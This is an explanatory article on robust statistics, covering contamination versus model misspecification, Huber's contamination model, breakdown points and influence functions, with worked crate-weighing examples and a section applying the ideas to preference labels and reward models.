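# Robust statistics: protection against corrupted data and against a wrong model

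## What is the difference between corrupted data and a wrong model?

Robust statistics deals with estimation when some of the data, or some of the assumptions behind them, are bad. A robust method is meant to give an answer close to the one that clean data would have given, as long as only a limited minority of observations depart from the assumed pattern. The field took its modern form in the 1960s, beginning with work by John Tukey and Peter Huber. Hampel (2001), another of the founders, calls it "the stability theory of statistical procedures" in his short overview, *Robust statistics*.

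A *statistical model* is a set of assumptions about how data come about, usually with one or more unknown numbers, called *parameters*. Suppose somebody weighs a crate ten times and assumes that each reading equals the crate's true weight plus a small error, as likely to be positive as negative. The true weight is then the parameter. An *estimator* is a rule for turning data into a guess at a parameter. Two obvious estimators of the crate's weight are the mean and the median of the readings. The median is the middle reading when the readings are in order or, with ten readings, the halfway point between the fifth and the sixth.

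Metrologists split the error of a reading into two parts. JCGM, the international committee that maintains their vocabulary, defines *random error* as the part that varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next, and *systematic error* as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Metrologists generally assume that random error averages out to zero. Statisticians mostly call systematic error *bias*. According to *Bias, Statistical*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, bias in this sense can occur without prejudice or intent.

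In symbols, reading number i is

x_i = μ + b + e_i

where μ is the true weight, b the bias and e_i the random error of that reading. Without b this is the formula in DePaul University's *Ideal Measurement Model*, a course note, which then adds the extra term because real measurements usually involve some bias. Averaging n readings gives μ + b plus the average of the random errors. If those errors are independent, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred readings cut its typical size to a tenth of what it is for one. The b stays whole.

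Macmillan's textbook chapter *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate* describes a rusty bathroom scale that reads 3 pounds high and also sticks. Someone who weighs 130 pounds steps on it three times and gets 132, 134 and 131.5 pounds, an average of 132.5. More weighings would bring the average closer to 133. Eisenhart (1963), in *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, separated *precision*, the closeness of readings to one another, from *accuracy*, their closeness to the truth. He described bias as the tendency of a measurement process to measure something other than what its users intended.

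### Ten weighings

Let the crate weigh exactly 70 kg, and let a sound scale give these readings:

69.8, 70.1, 69.9, 70.0, 70.2, 69.9, 70.1, 70.0, 69.8, 70.2

The mean and the median are both 70.0. Now let whoever writes the numbers down lose the decimal point in the last one, so that 70.2 becomes 702. The mean jumps to 133.2 kg, which is nowhere near any of the ten readings. The median is still 70.0, because it depends on the order of the readings and 702 sits at the top of that order just as 70.2 did. (Had the slip turned a 69.8 into 698, a low reading would have moved to the top and the median would have risen to 70.05. Few people would mind.)

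If the crate is instead on a scale that reads 2 kg heavy, and everyone copies the numbers correctly, every reading rises by 2 kg, and so do the mean and the median.

| Weighings of a 70 kg crate | Mean (kg) | Median (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound scale, no slip | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Sound scale, one reading ten times too large | 133.2 | 70.0 |
| Scale 2 kg heavy, no slip | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Scale 2 kg heavy, one reading ten times too large | 137.0 | 72.0 |

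The median protects against the copying slip wherever it occurs, but on the scale that reads heavy it is exactly as wrong as the mean of the correctly copied readings. No other way of combining the ten numbers would help, because a 72 kg crate on an accurate scale could have produced the same numbers. The same problem occurs with real instruments. The US National Bureau of Standards acquired a 10-gram prototype weight in 1940 and weighed it once a week for many years. The first five readings that DePaul University lists range from 9.999591 to 9.999601 grams, so they agree to within 0.00001 grams, but all are about 0.0004 grams below ten grams. Nobody could tell from those five readings alone whether the prototype was light or the balance read low.

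Hampel's *Robust Estimation* (1973) lists lost decimal points among the "gross errors" found in ordinary data, along with copying mistakes and accidental measurements of the wrong thing. Hampel estimated that 5 to 10 percent of values are usually wrong, and cited a spot check of medical data in a clinic that found 8 to 12 percent. Protection against such errors is worth having despite its limits.

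### Contamination, misspecification and shared error

The lost decimal point is an instance of *contamination*, in which a limited fraction of the data is corrupted and the rest follow the assumed model. Huber introduced the standard formula for contamination in 1964. The *contamination fraction*, written ε, is the largest share of the data that the analyst assumes to be corrupt, here one reading in ten. A *robust estimator* is one whose error stays bounded under contamination up to some fraction. The median is robust in this sense, but the mean is not, because a single large enough reading can move it by any amount.

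With the heavy scale, by contrast, nobody made a mistake, but the assumption that readings centre on the true weight is false for all ten of them. This is *structural misspecification*, an error in the assumed relation between the data and the quantity sought. The extra 2 kg is also a *shared error*, an error that pushes most observations the same way. Every shared error of this kind is a misspecification, but some misspecifications don't push the data in any one direction.

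A dropped stone falls about 5t² metres in t seconds. A student measures the fall without error at evenly spaced moments during the first second and fits a straight line to the distances by least squares. The line has a slope of about 5 metres per second, and it runs above the true curve in the middle of the range and below it at both ends. Another student does the same between one and two seconds and gets a slope of about 15. Extended to three seconds, the two lines predict falls of roughly 14 and 34 metres, but the stone has fallen about 45. Neither student has a bad data point to throw out, and there is no true slope to find because the relation is a curve.

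A correction can also use a wrong relation. Eisenhart gives the case of Albert Michelson, who measured the speed of light at Annapolis in 1879 and adjusted his results for temperature. The adjustment covered thermal expansion but not changes in the refractive index of the air due to humidity, which rises and falls with temperature at Annapolis in June and July. Michelson's results still depended on temperature after the "temperature correction".

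Whether an error counts as contamination or misspecification depends on how much of the data it affects, not on its cause. Suppose only the last two of the ten weighings were made on the heavy scale. Those readings become 71.8 and 72.2, the median is 70.05, and the faulty scale counts as 20 percent contamination. If instead the other eight were made on the heavy scale and those two on the sound one, the median is 71.95 and the two correct readings look like the outliers. Robust estimation concentrates on the behaviour of the bulk of the data, as Hampel wrote in 1973, so it works well as long as the bulk is right.

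Small errors in every observation further blur the boundary between corrupted data and a wrong model. Statisticians measure the gap between two distributions by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes a strong form of contamination, in which an adversary may alter data points as well as add them, and notes that it includes data from any distribution within a small total variation distance of the assumed one. Some model misspecification therefore counts as contamination. If readings of the crate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 150 grams, a scale that reads 10 grams heavy changes the probability of any event by less than 3 percentage points, and the theory can treat the error as contamination of under 3 percent. If the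 scale reads 2 kg heavy, the distance is practically 1, its maximum, because a sound scale would almost never show more than 71 kg and the heavy scale almost always would.

### Preference labels and reward models

The same distinction matters for the training of chatbots. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick one. A *preference label* is a record of which of two responses a rater judged better. The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a score r and assumes that

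P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Chess ratings also use the gap between two players' points to predict who wins. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the fitted scores as a proxy and warns against reading them as absolute measurements.

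A *reward model*, now usually a large neural network, takes a response and returns such a score. Developers fit it by maximising the probability of the observed labels, which amounts to minimising the sum of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all labelled pairs. They then use it as a training target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long, a network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward.

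Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, collected rankings of the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts, fitted a reward model and trained the language model to score highly on it. On their test prompts, raters preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective.

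In the crate example, the labels correspond to the readings and the scores to the parameters, but it is less clear what corresponds to the true weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that a reward model approximates human preferences and not the true reward, which nobody observes. Ouyang and colleagues likewise claimed only to have aligned their models with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. A taste that all the raters share is an error only if the developers wanted something other than those preferences, such as correct answers. Eisenhart had already observed that no one can usefully define the "true value" of a physical quantity apart from the purpose for which people need it.

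Labels go wrong in ways that resemble both the lost decimal point and the heavy scale. Raters hurry, misread and click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues protected their model against this contamination by assuming a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from σ(r_A − r_B) to 0.05 + 0.9 σ(r_A − r_B). The "wrong" answer then has at least a 5 percent chance however far apart the two clips' scores are, so one absurd label can no longer force a large change in the scores.

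But a rater may also reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and many raters may share this bias. Suppose B is the better answer by 0.5 points, but A sounds more confident and every rater in effect adds a full point for that. A now leads by 0.5 and wins about 62 percent of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to enough of these labels will put A ahead by 0.5, and more labels will only make that estimate more precise. Allowing for random choices by raters doesn't help. If a tenth of the choices are random, A's share falls to 61 percent, but the formula corrects for the randomness and the fitted lead is again 0.5 in favour of the worse answer.

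Any large set of preference labels is likely to contain errors from careless clicks and from habits that many raters share. The weighings suggest that robust methods protect against the careless clicks but not the shared habits. They may offer some protection in intermediate cases, such as when a straight line is fitted to a curve or when only a third of the raters share a habit.

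## What does Huber's contamination model assume and promise?

The contamination model grew out of an old dispute about how to measure spread. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the *mean deviation* is the average distance itself. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington maintained that the mean deviation worked better on his data. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that for exactly normal data the standard deviation is best. The mean deviation is then only 88 percent as *efficient*, meaning that it needs 100 readings to match what the standard deviation achieves with 88. Fisher's proof won, and the mean deviation all but disappeared from practice, as Hampel (1997) recalls in *Is statistics too difficult?*

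John Tukey reopened the matter in 1960. He mixed two normal distributions with the same centre, drawing most of the readings from one and a few from the other, which had three times the standard deviation. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, describes how Tukey asked his readers to think long and carefully about whether the wide readings would raise or lower the relative efficiency of the mean deviation. They raise it very quickly. The mean deviation overtakes the standard deviation once 0.18 percent of the readings, about 2 in 1,000, come from the wide distribution. (Tukey gave the figure as 1.8 percent, and Huber later corrected it.) At 5 percent the mean deviation is about twice as efficient. This happens because the standard deviation squares each reading's distance from the centre, so a reading three times as far out as usual counts nine times as much, compared with three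 times as much in the mean deviation.

Nobody would notice two such readings in a thousand, especially since about two-thirds of the wide readings fall within three ordinary standard deviations of the centre. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had modelled measurement errors with mixtures of normal distributions in 1886. But in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) credits Tukey with recognising how sensitive some standard procedures are to departures that look negligible.

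The mean loses less efficiency than the standard deviation, but the loss is still large. According to Hampel's 1973 survey, its efficiency falls to about 70 percent when wide readings make up 10 percent of the data, roughly the same as the median's. A mean that leaves out the lowest and highest 6 percent of the readings keeps its efficiency above about 95 percent at every contamination level from 0 to 10 percent.

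In 1997 Hampel put the share of gross errors at 1 to 10 percent in routine scientific data, and often higher in fields such as medicine. His 1973 survey contains some of the evidence. One engineer put the share of "wild shots" in engineering data at about 10 percent. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel considered anything from under 1 percent to 20 percent usual in industrial data, and mentioned as a rarity a set of about 3,000 values in which he could find nothing wrong. A check of earthquake recordings read at different stations found 5 percent certain errors and another 2 percent suspected errors. The survey's figures are more than fifty years old and come from particular data sets, so they are only a rough guide today. They also measure gross errors, which are not the same as outliers. Hampel pointed out that some outliers are correct and may be the most valuable observations in the set,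 and that a gross error can go unnoticed among the good readings.

### The parts of the model

Stigler (2010) credits George Box with the word "robustness", which dates from the 1950s. Huber's paper of 1964 supplied the definitions. Hampel (1992), in his *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, considers them the first comprehensive mathematical account of what it means for a model to be approximately valid. The central formula is

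F = (1 − ε)F_θ + εH

F is the actual distribution of the readings. F_θ is the distribution the analyst assumes, and θ is the parameter to be estimated. For the crate, F_θ could be a normal distribution centred on the true weight. H is the distribution of the corrupted readings. Each reading independently comes from F_θ with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε, and nobody is told which. If ε is 0.1, a hundred readings will contain about ten corrupted ones, though seven or thirteen would not be unusual.

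The analyst must choose a value for ε but assumes nothing about H. H may produce a single repeated value, widely scattered values, or a cluster right next to the good readings. H may even equal F_θ, in which case nothing is wrong with the data. So an analyst who sets ε too high loses some precision but keeps the protection.

Tukey's mixture is the special case in which H is a wider normal distribution. Another special case is the allowance Christiano and colleagues made for raters who answer at random, where ε = 0.1 and H is a fair coin. Because the model allows any H, it also covers much worse cases. If two responses are equally good but the corrupted tenth of the labels all favour the first, the first wins 55 percent of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels then scores it 0.2 higher than the second, when the two scores should be equal.

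The model also assumes that the readings are independent. Hampel thought this the least realistic assumption in ordinary statistics. He argued that even careful measurements in physics and chemistry are correlated over long periods, for reasons nobody fully understands. In one series of 135 chemical measurements, the true variance of the mean was about 20 times what it would have been under independence, so the series estimated the mean about as precisely as seven independent measurements would. A contamination model with independent readings does not describe this kind of error, whatever the value of ε.

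### The median's worst case

As the sample grows, its mean approaches θ + ε(m − θ), where m is the mean of H. Since m can be any number, the error can be arbitrarily large.

The median's error does have a limit, and it takes only a few lines to find. Assume that the good readings follow a normal distribution with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. To push the median as far up as possible, an opponent should put all of H on the high side. Let b be the resulting median. Half of all the readings must lie below b, and all of those are good ones, because the corrupted readings are above it. Good readings make up a share 1 − ε of the total, and a fraction Φ(b) of them lies below b, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than b. So

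(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

This b is the *maximum bias* of the median, the largest error that a given fraction of contamination can cause with unlimited data. If the 100 highest of 1,000 readings are bad, the median is roughly the 500th of the 900 good readings. In a normal distribution, 55.6 percent of good readings fall below that point, which lies 0.14 standard deviations above the centre.

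| Contamination fraction ε | Share of good readings below the median | Maximum bias (standard deviations) | For a scale with a standard deviation of 150 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.013 | 2 g |
| 0.05 | 52.6% | 0.07 | 10 g |
| 0.1 | 55.6% | 0.14 | 21 g |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 0.32 | 48 g |
| 0.3 | 71.4% | 0.57 | 85 g |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 0.97 | 145 g |
| 0.5 | 100% | unbounded | unbounded |

For small ε the bias is about 1.25ε. It grows faster as ε increases, and at one half (the median's breakdown point) the corrupted readings can move the median any distance. How far away the bad readings are doesn't matter. At ε = 0.1, a cluster of them 0.2 standard deviations above the centre moves the median exactly as far as one at 702 kg, and no one looking at the data would notice the closer cluster.

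More data does not reduce this bias. With a tenth of the readings corrupted in the worst way, the random error of the median is about 1.4/√n standard deviations. At 100 readings it is 0.14, as large as the bias. At 10,000 readings it is 0.014, but the bias is still 0.14.

Huber showed that no estimator can do better than the median, at least among those that move up by 1 kg when every reading does, because the same data can have two explanations. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves this by constructing a distribution. For the crate, the distribution follows nine-tenths of a normal curve centred on 70 kg up to 70.021 kg, and nine-tenths of the same curve centred on 70.042 kg above that point. The two pieces together make a complete, symmetric distribution. An analyst could equally well read it as a crate of 70 kg with a tenth of the readings corrupted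 upwards or a crate of 70.042 kg with a tenth corrupted downwards. Any estimate must be at least 21 grams out in one of the two cases. The median gives 70.021 kg, which is 21 grams out in both.

The readings from the heavy scale also had two explanations, but contamination leaves the true value undetermined only within a range whose width depends on ε.

### Huber's loss function

The median pays for its small bias with a large random error. On clean normal data its variance is 57 percent higher than that of the mean. Huber's best-known theorem is about estimators that lose less. It concerns *M-estimators*, each of which picks the value T that minimises a sum of losses,

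Σ ρ(x_i − T)

With the loss ρ(t) = t² the answer is the mean, and with ρ(t) = |t| it is the median. Huber's own loss is a combination of the two:

ρ(t) = t²/2 when |t| ≤ k, and ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 when |t| > k

Each reading pulls the estimate towards itself, and the strength of the pull equals the slope of the loss. Under Huber's loss, the pull grows with distance up to the cut-off k and stays at k beyond it. For the mean, the pull grows without limit, and for the median, it is equally strong for every reading.

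The theorem treats estimation as a contest. A statistician chooses the loss function, and an opponent who knows that choice picks an H symmetric around the true value to make the variance of the estimate as large as possible. Huber found a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its own. The statistician's choice is *minimax*, meaning that it makes the largest possible variance as small as it can be.

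The opponent's best choice is a distribution whose density is the normal density multiplied by 1 − ε within a distance k of the centre. Beyond k the density falls off exponentially, in proportion to e^(−k|t|), so all the contamination lies outside the cut-off. If the statistician knew that the readings came from this distribution, the best large-sample method would be maximum likelihood, which minimises the negative logarithm of the density. Apart from constants, that negative logarithm is t²/2 in the normal middle and k|t| in the exponential tails, which gives the two parts of Huber's loss.

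The worst tails are exponential rather than heavier because the wilder readings that heavier tails produce are easy to discount. In an exponential tail, how far a reading lies beyond the cut-off k gives no further information about the centre, so the statistician gains nothing by treating distant readings differently from those just past k.

The cut-off depends on ε through the equation

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

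where φ is the standard normal density. For ε = 0.01 it gives k = 1.95, for 0.05 it gives 1.40, for 0.1 it gives 1.14 and for 0.2 it gives 0.86. More expected contamination means a lower cut-off and an estimator closer to the median. These values are in standard deviations of the good readings, which the analyst usually has to estimate from the same contaminated data.

The variance formulas in *Short course on robust statistics* allow a comparison at 10 percent contamination. Each entry is the estimate's large-sample variance multiplied by the number of readings, when the good readings have a standard deviation of 1.

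| Estimator | Clean normal data | Worst symmetric contamination, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 |

An increase of 8 percent in the variance on clean data is a modest price for this protection.

### What symmetry leaves out

If H is symmetric around the true value, errors on the two sides cancel, so in large samples neither the median nor Huber's estimator is biased and only the variance is a concern. But real gross errors are often lopsided. For example, a lost decimal point can only make a weight larger. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, stress that Huber's variance theorem covers only symmetric contamination, whereas his result on the median's bias covers all contamination.

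To show what can go wrong, they simulated 10,000 normal samples for each of several sizes and contamination levels, placed the bad readings 4 standard deviations above the centre, and computed Huber's estimate with a conventional 95 percent confidence interval. With 20 percent contamination, the interval contained the true value in 82 percent of samples of 20 readings, 45 percent of samples of 50, 8 percent of samples of 100 and none of the samples of 200. Even with 5 percent contamination, it contained the true value in only 82 percent of samples of 200. As the samples grew, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The estimator's error stayed bounded, as expected, but the conventional interval makes no allowance for bias.

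To keep its stated coverage under contamination, a confidence interval must allow for the maximum bias. Fraiman and colleagues worked out the shortest intervals that do this. At 10 percent contamination, a 95 percent interval extends 0.62 standard deviations either side of the estimate with 20 readings and 0.24 with 500, and it cannot fall below 0.14 however large the sample. The best estimator is almost exactly Huber's, with a cut-off that falls from 0.79 at 20 readings to 0.34 at 500. Lowering the cut-off moves the estimator towards the median and reduces the bias, which makes sense with a large sample because the random error is already small.

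### Other ways to corrupt a sample

In Huber's model, H is fixed before anyone draws the data. Computer scientists often assume a stronger adversary, who sees the finished sample and replaces any εn of the n readings with values of their choice. This adversary can remove low readings as well as add high ones. Replacing the lowest tenth with very high values moves the median to the 60th percentile of the original readings, a bias of 0.25 standard deviations instead of the 0.14 in Huber's model. The bias is still roughly proportional to ε when ε is small, and *Short course on robust statistics* proves that for normal data no estimator can improve on the median by more than a constant factor, even against this adversary.

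Because this stronger form of contamination can remove readings, it can also include the scale that reads 10 grams heavy. Such a scale makes very low readings rarer than they should be. Huber's mixture can't reproduce that exactly, because it reduces the assumed distribution by the same factor everywhere and then only adds to it.

Another variant allows every distribution whose cumulative probabilities stay within ε of those of the normal distribution. This set contains all of Huber's contaminated distributions and others. Huber solved the symmetric case for ε up to about 0.03, and *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) extended the solution to larger values.

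Heavy-tailed data can look just like contaminated data, with a few readings far from the rest, but every heavy-tailed reading comes from the distribution of interest. Statisticians have disagreed about how heavy the tails of real data are. Huber remembered having to persuade Tukey to include one moderately heavy-tailed distribution in a 1970–71 study, because Tukey thought it too close to normal to be worth the trouble. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution's tails were too long to be of practical interest.

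Some of the same estimators work for both problems, but their guarantees differ. With heavy tails and a finite variance, the error does go to zero as the amount of data grows. One method divides the readings into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. For 11,100 readings in 111 blocks, the error stays below 0.2 standard deviations except with a probability of about one in a million. At the same probability, the general guarantee for the plain mean is an error below about 9.5 standard deviations.

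Discounting extreme values can also be a mistake. In 1973, Hampel gave the example of someone who wants the average of a set of incomes. The few very large incomes are part of that average, so an estimator that limits their influence will give too low a figure.

### What counts as a small deviation

People often describe robust methods as protection against small deviations from the model. In Huber's formula, "small" refers to the share of readings affected. The errors can be any size, so a reading of 702 kg is as acceptable as one of 71. The formula does require that a share of at least 1 − ε of the readings comes from F_θ *with the correct θ*. The bounds in the table limit the distance between the estimate and the θ that describes those good readings, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that this θ is the weight of the crate.

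The readings from the heavy scale fit the assumed model perfectly with θ = 72. If copying errors corrupt a tenth of them, the median of a very large sample will lie within 21 grams of 72 kg rather than of 70 kg.

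## How do robust estimators work, and how much corruption can they survive?

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make its estimate arbitrarily wrong. Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 doctoral thesis, for distributions rather than finite samples. According to *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005), David Donoho and Huber developed the simpler version for finite samples in the early 1980s. In their version, an opponent picks k of the n readings and replaces them with any numbers. The breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k that lets the opponent move the estimate arbitrarily far.

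One wild reading can drag the mean any distance, so its breakdown point is 1/n. (Some authors instead count the largest fraction that an estimator survives, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 0.) A *trimmed mean* drops the g lowest and g highest readings and averages the rest, so breaking it takes g + 1 wild readings on the same side. If it drops a tenth of a large sample at each end, its breakdown point is about 10 percent. The median of ten readings is the average of the fifth and sixth in order. Four wild readings on the high side leave both places to good readings, but a fifth takes the sixth place and can drag the median any distance, so the breakdown point is 5/10.

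### The limit of one half

No *equivariant* estimator can do better than the median in this respect, and the lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) contain a short proof. An estimator is equivariant if adding c to every reading adds c to the estimate. The mean, the median and every trimmed mean have this property.

An equivariant estimator, which shifts along with the data, can't survive the corruption of five readings out of ten. If it could, then for any given set of ten readings, replacing any five would move the estimate by at most some number B. Now suppose we add a number c, greater than 2B, to each of the last five readings. The new set differs from the original in five places, so its estimate lies within B of the original estimate. The new set also differs in five places from the set in which all ten readings are c higher. The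 estimate for that set is the original estimate plus c, and the same limit B applies to changes in it because the estimator is equivariant. The new set's estimate must therefore also lie within B of the original estimate plus c. It can't be within B of both values, because they are more than 2B apart.

If five readings are near 70 kg and five are near 170 kg, the crate may weigh 70 kg, with five readings 100 kg too high, or 170 kg, with five readings 100 kg too low.

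The proof needs equivariance. A rule that always gives an estimate of 70 kg has a breakdown point of 1 but is useless. Some sensible rules also escape the limit. If the analyst knows that no crate weighs more than 200 kg, any estimate restricted to the range from 0 to 200 kg has a bounded error. The limit also describes only the worst case. Davies and Gather point out that if a small part of the data lies very close to a straight line and the rest is scattered noise, it may be possible to find the line even when 99 percent of the data are noise.

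### Ten readings with two mistakes

Let the person who writes down the crate's weight make two slips. The fifth reading, 70.2, becomes 72.0 because two digits change places, and the tenth, also 70.2, becomes 702. The ten numbers in order are

69.8, 69.8, 69.9, 69.9, 70.0, 70.0, 70.1, 70.1, 72.0, 702

Deleting outliers before averaging can fail because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. A common rule deletes every reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. Here the mean is 133.4 kg and the standard deviation is 200 kg, so the rule keeps the 702 kg reading, which is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. The rule can't delete any reading from a sample of ten, because none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

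The 72.0 looks ordinary because it is only 0.3 standard deviations below the mean. This is *masking*, in which outliers hide one another or themselves. If somebody deletes the 702 by hand, the 72.0 is then 2.6 standard deviations from the new mean, and the rule still keeps it.

The opposite problem is *swamping*, in which outliers make good points look like outliers. The mean of 133.4 kg is 61 kg from the wrong reading of 72.0 but more than 63 kg from every correct one, so deleting the two readings farthest from the mean would remove the 702 and a correct 69.8.

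Robust estimators of the centre and the spread avoid both problems. The median is 70.0 kg. The usual robust measure of spread is the *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. Here it is 0.1 kg. Dividing it by 0.6745 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of normal data and gives 0.148 kg. The 72.0 kg reading is more than 13 of these standard deviations above the median.

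Trimming one reading from each end leaves an average of 70.23, because the 72.0 is still there. If that slip had produced 720 instead, the 702 would remain after trimming and the average would be 149.0. Trimming two from each end gives 70.0 in either case.

*Huber's estimator.* Huber's loss limits each reading's influence on the estimate instead of deleting readings. A computer can find the estimate by taking weighted averages repeatedly. A reading within the cut-off distance of the current estimate gets a weight of 1, and a reading farther away gets a weight equal to the cut-off divided by its distance. The weighted average becomes the new estimate, and the weights are recalculated from it. The conventional cut-off is 1.345 standard deviations, which makes the estimator 95 percent as efficient as the mean on clean normal data. With the robust spread of 0.148 kg, the cut-off is about 0.2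 kg.

The estimate converges even from the corrupted mean of 133.4, moving to 77.9, 71.1, 70.37, 70.09, 70.02 and finally 70.00. At the end, the eight correct readings each have a weight of 1, the 72.0 has 0.1 and the 702 has 0.0003. Each wrong reading pulls the estimate upwards as hard as a reading 0.2 kg above it would. The result is perfect only by luck, because the two corrupted readings were both originally 70.2 and would have pulled just as hard.

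*A redescending estimator.* Under Huber's loss a distant reading never quite loses its pull. In a *redescending* M-estimator the pull rises with distance, falls again and reaches zero. Tukey's version gives a reading at distance r the weight

(1 − r²/c²)² when r < c, and 0 when r ≥ c

The conventional c is 4.685 standard deviations, about 0.7 kg here, and again gives 95 percent efficiency. If the calculation starts from the median, both wrong readings get a weight of zero, and the estimate moves to 69.95, the mean of the eight correct readings.

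The starting point now matters. If we start at the mean of 133.4, every reading is more than 0.7 kg away, so all the weights are zero and there is nothing to average. If we start at 702, only the wrong reading has any weight, so the estimate stays there. The sum of losses is much larger at 702 than at 69.95, but repeated reweighting can't move the estimate from 702 to 69.95. Huber's loss doesn't have this problem because its sum of losses is convex and so has no separate minima.

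Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that M-estimators whose pull levels off but never falls have a breakdown point of one half, like the median. Redescending estimators whose loss has a ceiling, such as Tukey's, typically have a slightly lower breakdown point, because an opponent can put all the corrupted readings at one spot, where they fit each other perfectly, while the good readings always scatter and so incur some loss wherever the estimate is. For normal data with a known spread, Tukey's estimator with the conventional c has a breakdown point of about 47 percent.

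### Influence functions

Hampel's other tool describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination. Mix a tiny share t of readings at the value x into a distribution F, see how far the estimate moves, and divide by t. As t shrinks, the result approaches the *influence function*:

IF(x) = lim (T((1 − t)F + tΔ_x) − T(F)) / t

where Δ_x is a distribution with all its probability at x. For an M-estimator, the influence of a reading is proportional to its pull, the slope of the loss at that distance. The table gives the values for normal data with a standard deviation of 1.

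| Distance of the extra reading above the centre | Mean | Median | Huber, cut-off 1.345 | Tukey, c = 4.685 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 0 |

The variance of an estimate times the number of readings equals the average squared influence over clean data. For the median, this is 1.25², or about 1.57. Hampel proved that the median has the smallest maximum influence of any M-estimator of a centre. He also proved that, for any given limit on the influence, Huber's estimator has the smallest variance on normal data. These are the same estimators that Huber had derived from a contest with an opponent.

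Multiplying the maximum influence by the contamination fraction ε gives a forecast of the maximum bias. Hampel and his co-authors suggested, as a rule of thumb, that this forecast is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. The rule seems to overstate the forecast's accuracy slightly for the median. At 12.5 percent contamination, a quarter of the median's breakdown point, the forecast is 0.16 standard deviations and the true maximum is 0.18. At 25 percent, half the breakdown point, the forecast is 0.31 and the true maximum is 0.43.

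Huber compared the two measures to properties of a bridge. The influence function gives the effect of a very small disturbance, and the breakdown point gives the size of disturbance at which the bridge collapses. Most practical questions concern disturbances between these extremes. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) ask how many observations an opponent would have to change to move an estimate by a set amount, and how far changing m observations can move it. They derive exact formulas for M-estimators such as Huber's. To push the estimate up, the opponent moves the m lowest readings far above the rest, where each pulls with the maximum force, and the estimate settles where the remaining readings balance them. For the ten sound readings of the crate, whose mean and median are both 70.0 kg, the largest possible shifts are as follows.

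| Readings changed | Mean | Trimmed, one at each end | Trimmed, two at each end | Huber, cut-off 0.2 kg | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unbounded | 50 g | 50 g | 50 g | 50 g |
| 2 | unbounded | unbounded | 100 g | 100 g | 100 g |
| 3 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | 167 g | 150 g |
| 4 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | 250 g | 200 g |
| 5 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

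For preference labels, such a count is also more useful than the breakdown point. The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, where Davies and Gather show that breakdown points close to 1 are easy to achieve. A mild penalty on large scores keeps the fit bounded as long as a few of the original data points remain uncorrupted. But a bounded error can still reverse a ranking. If response A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with response B, reversing 24 of A's wins is enough to put B ahead.

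### Can more data remove the bias?

An estimator is *consistent* if it approaches the true value as the sample grows. In Huber's model no equivariant estimator can be consistent, because the same data can have two explanations. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) examines a milder case, in which every corrupted reading is more extreme than all the good ones.

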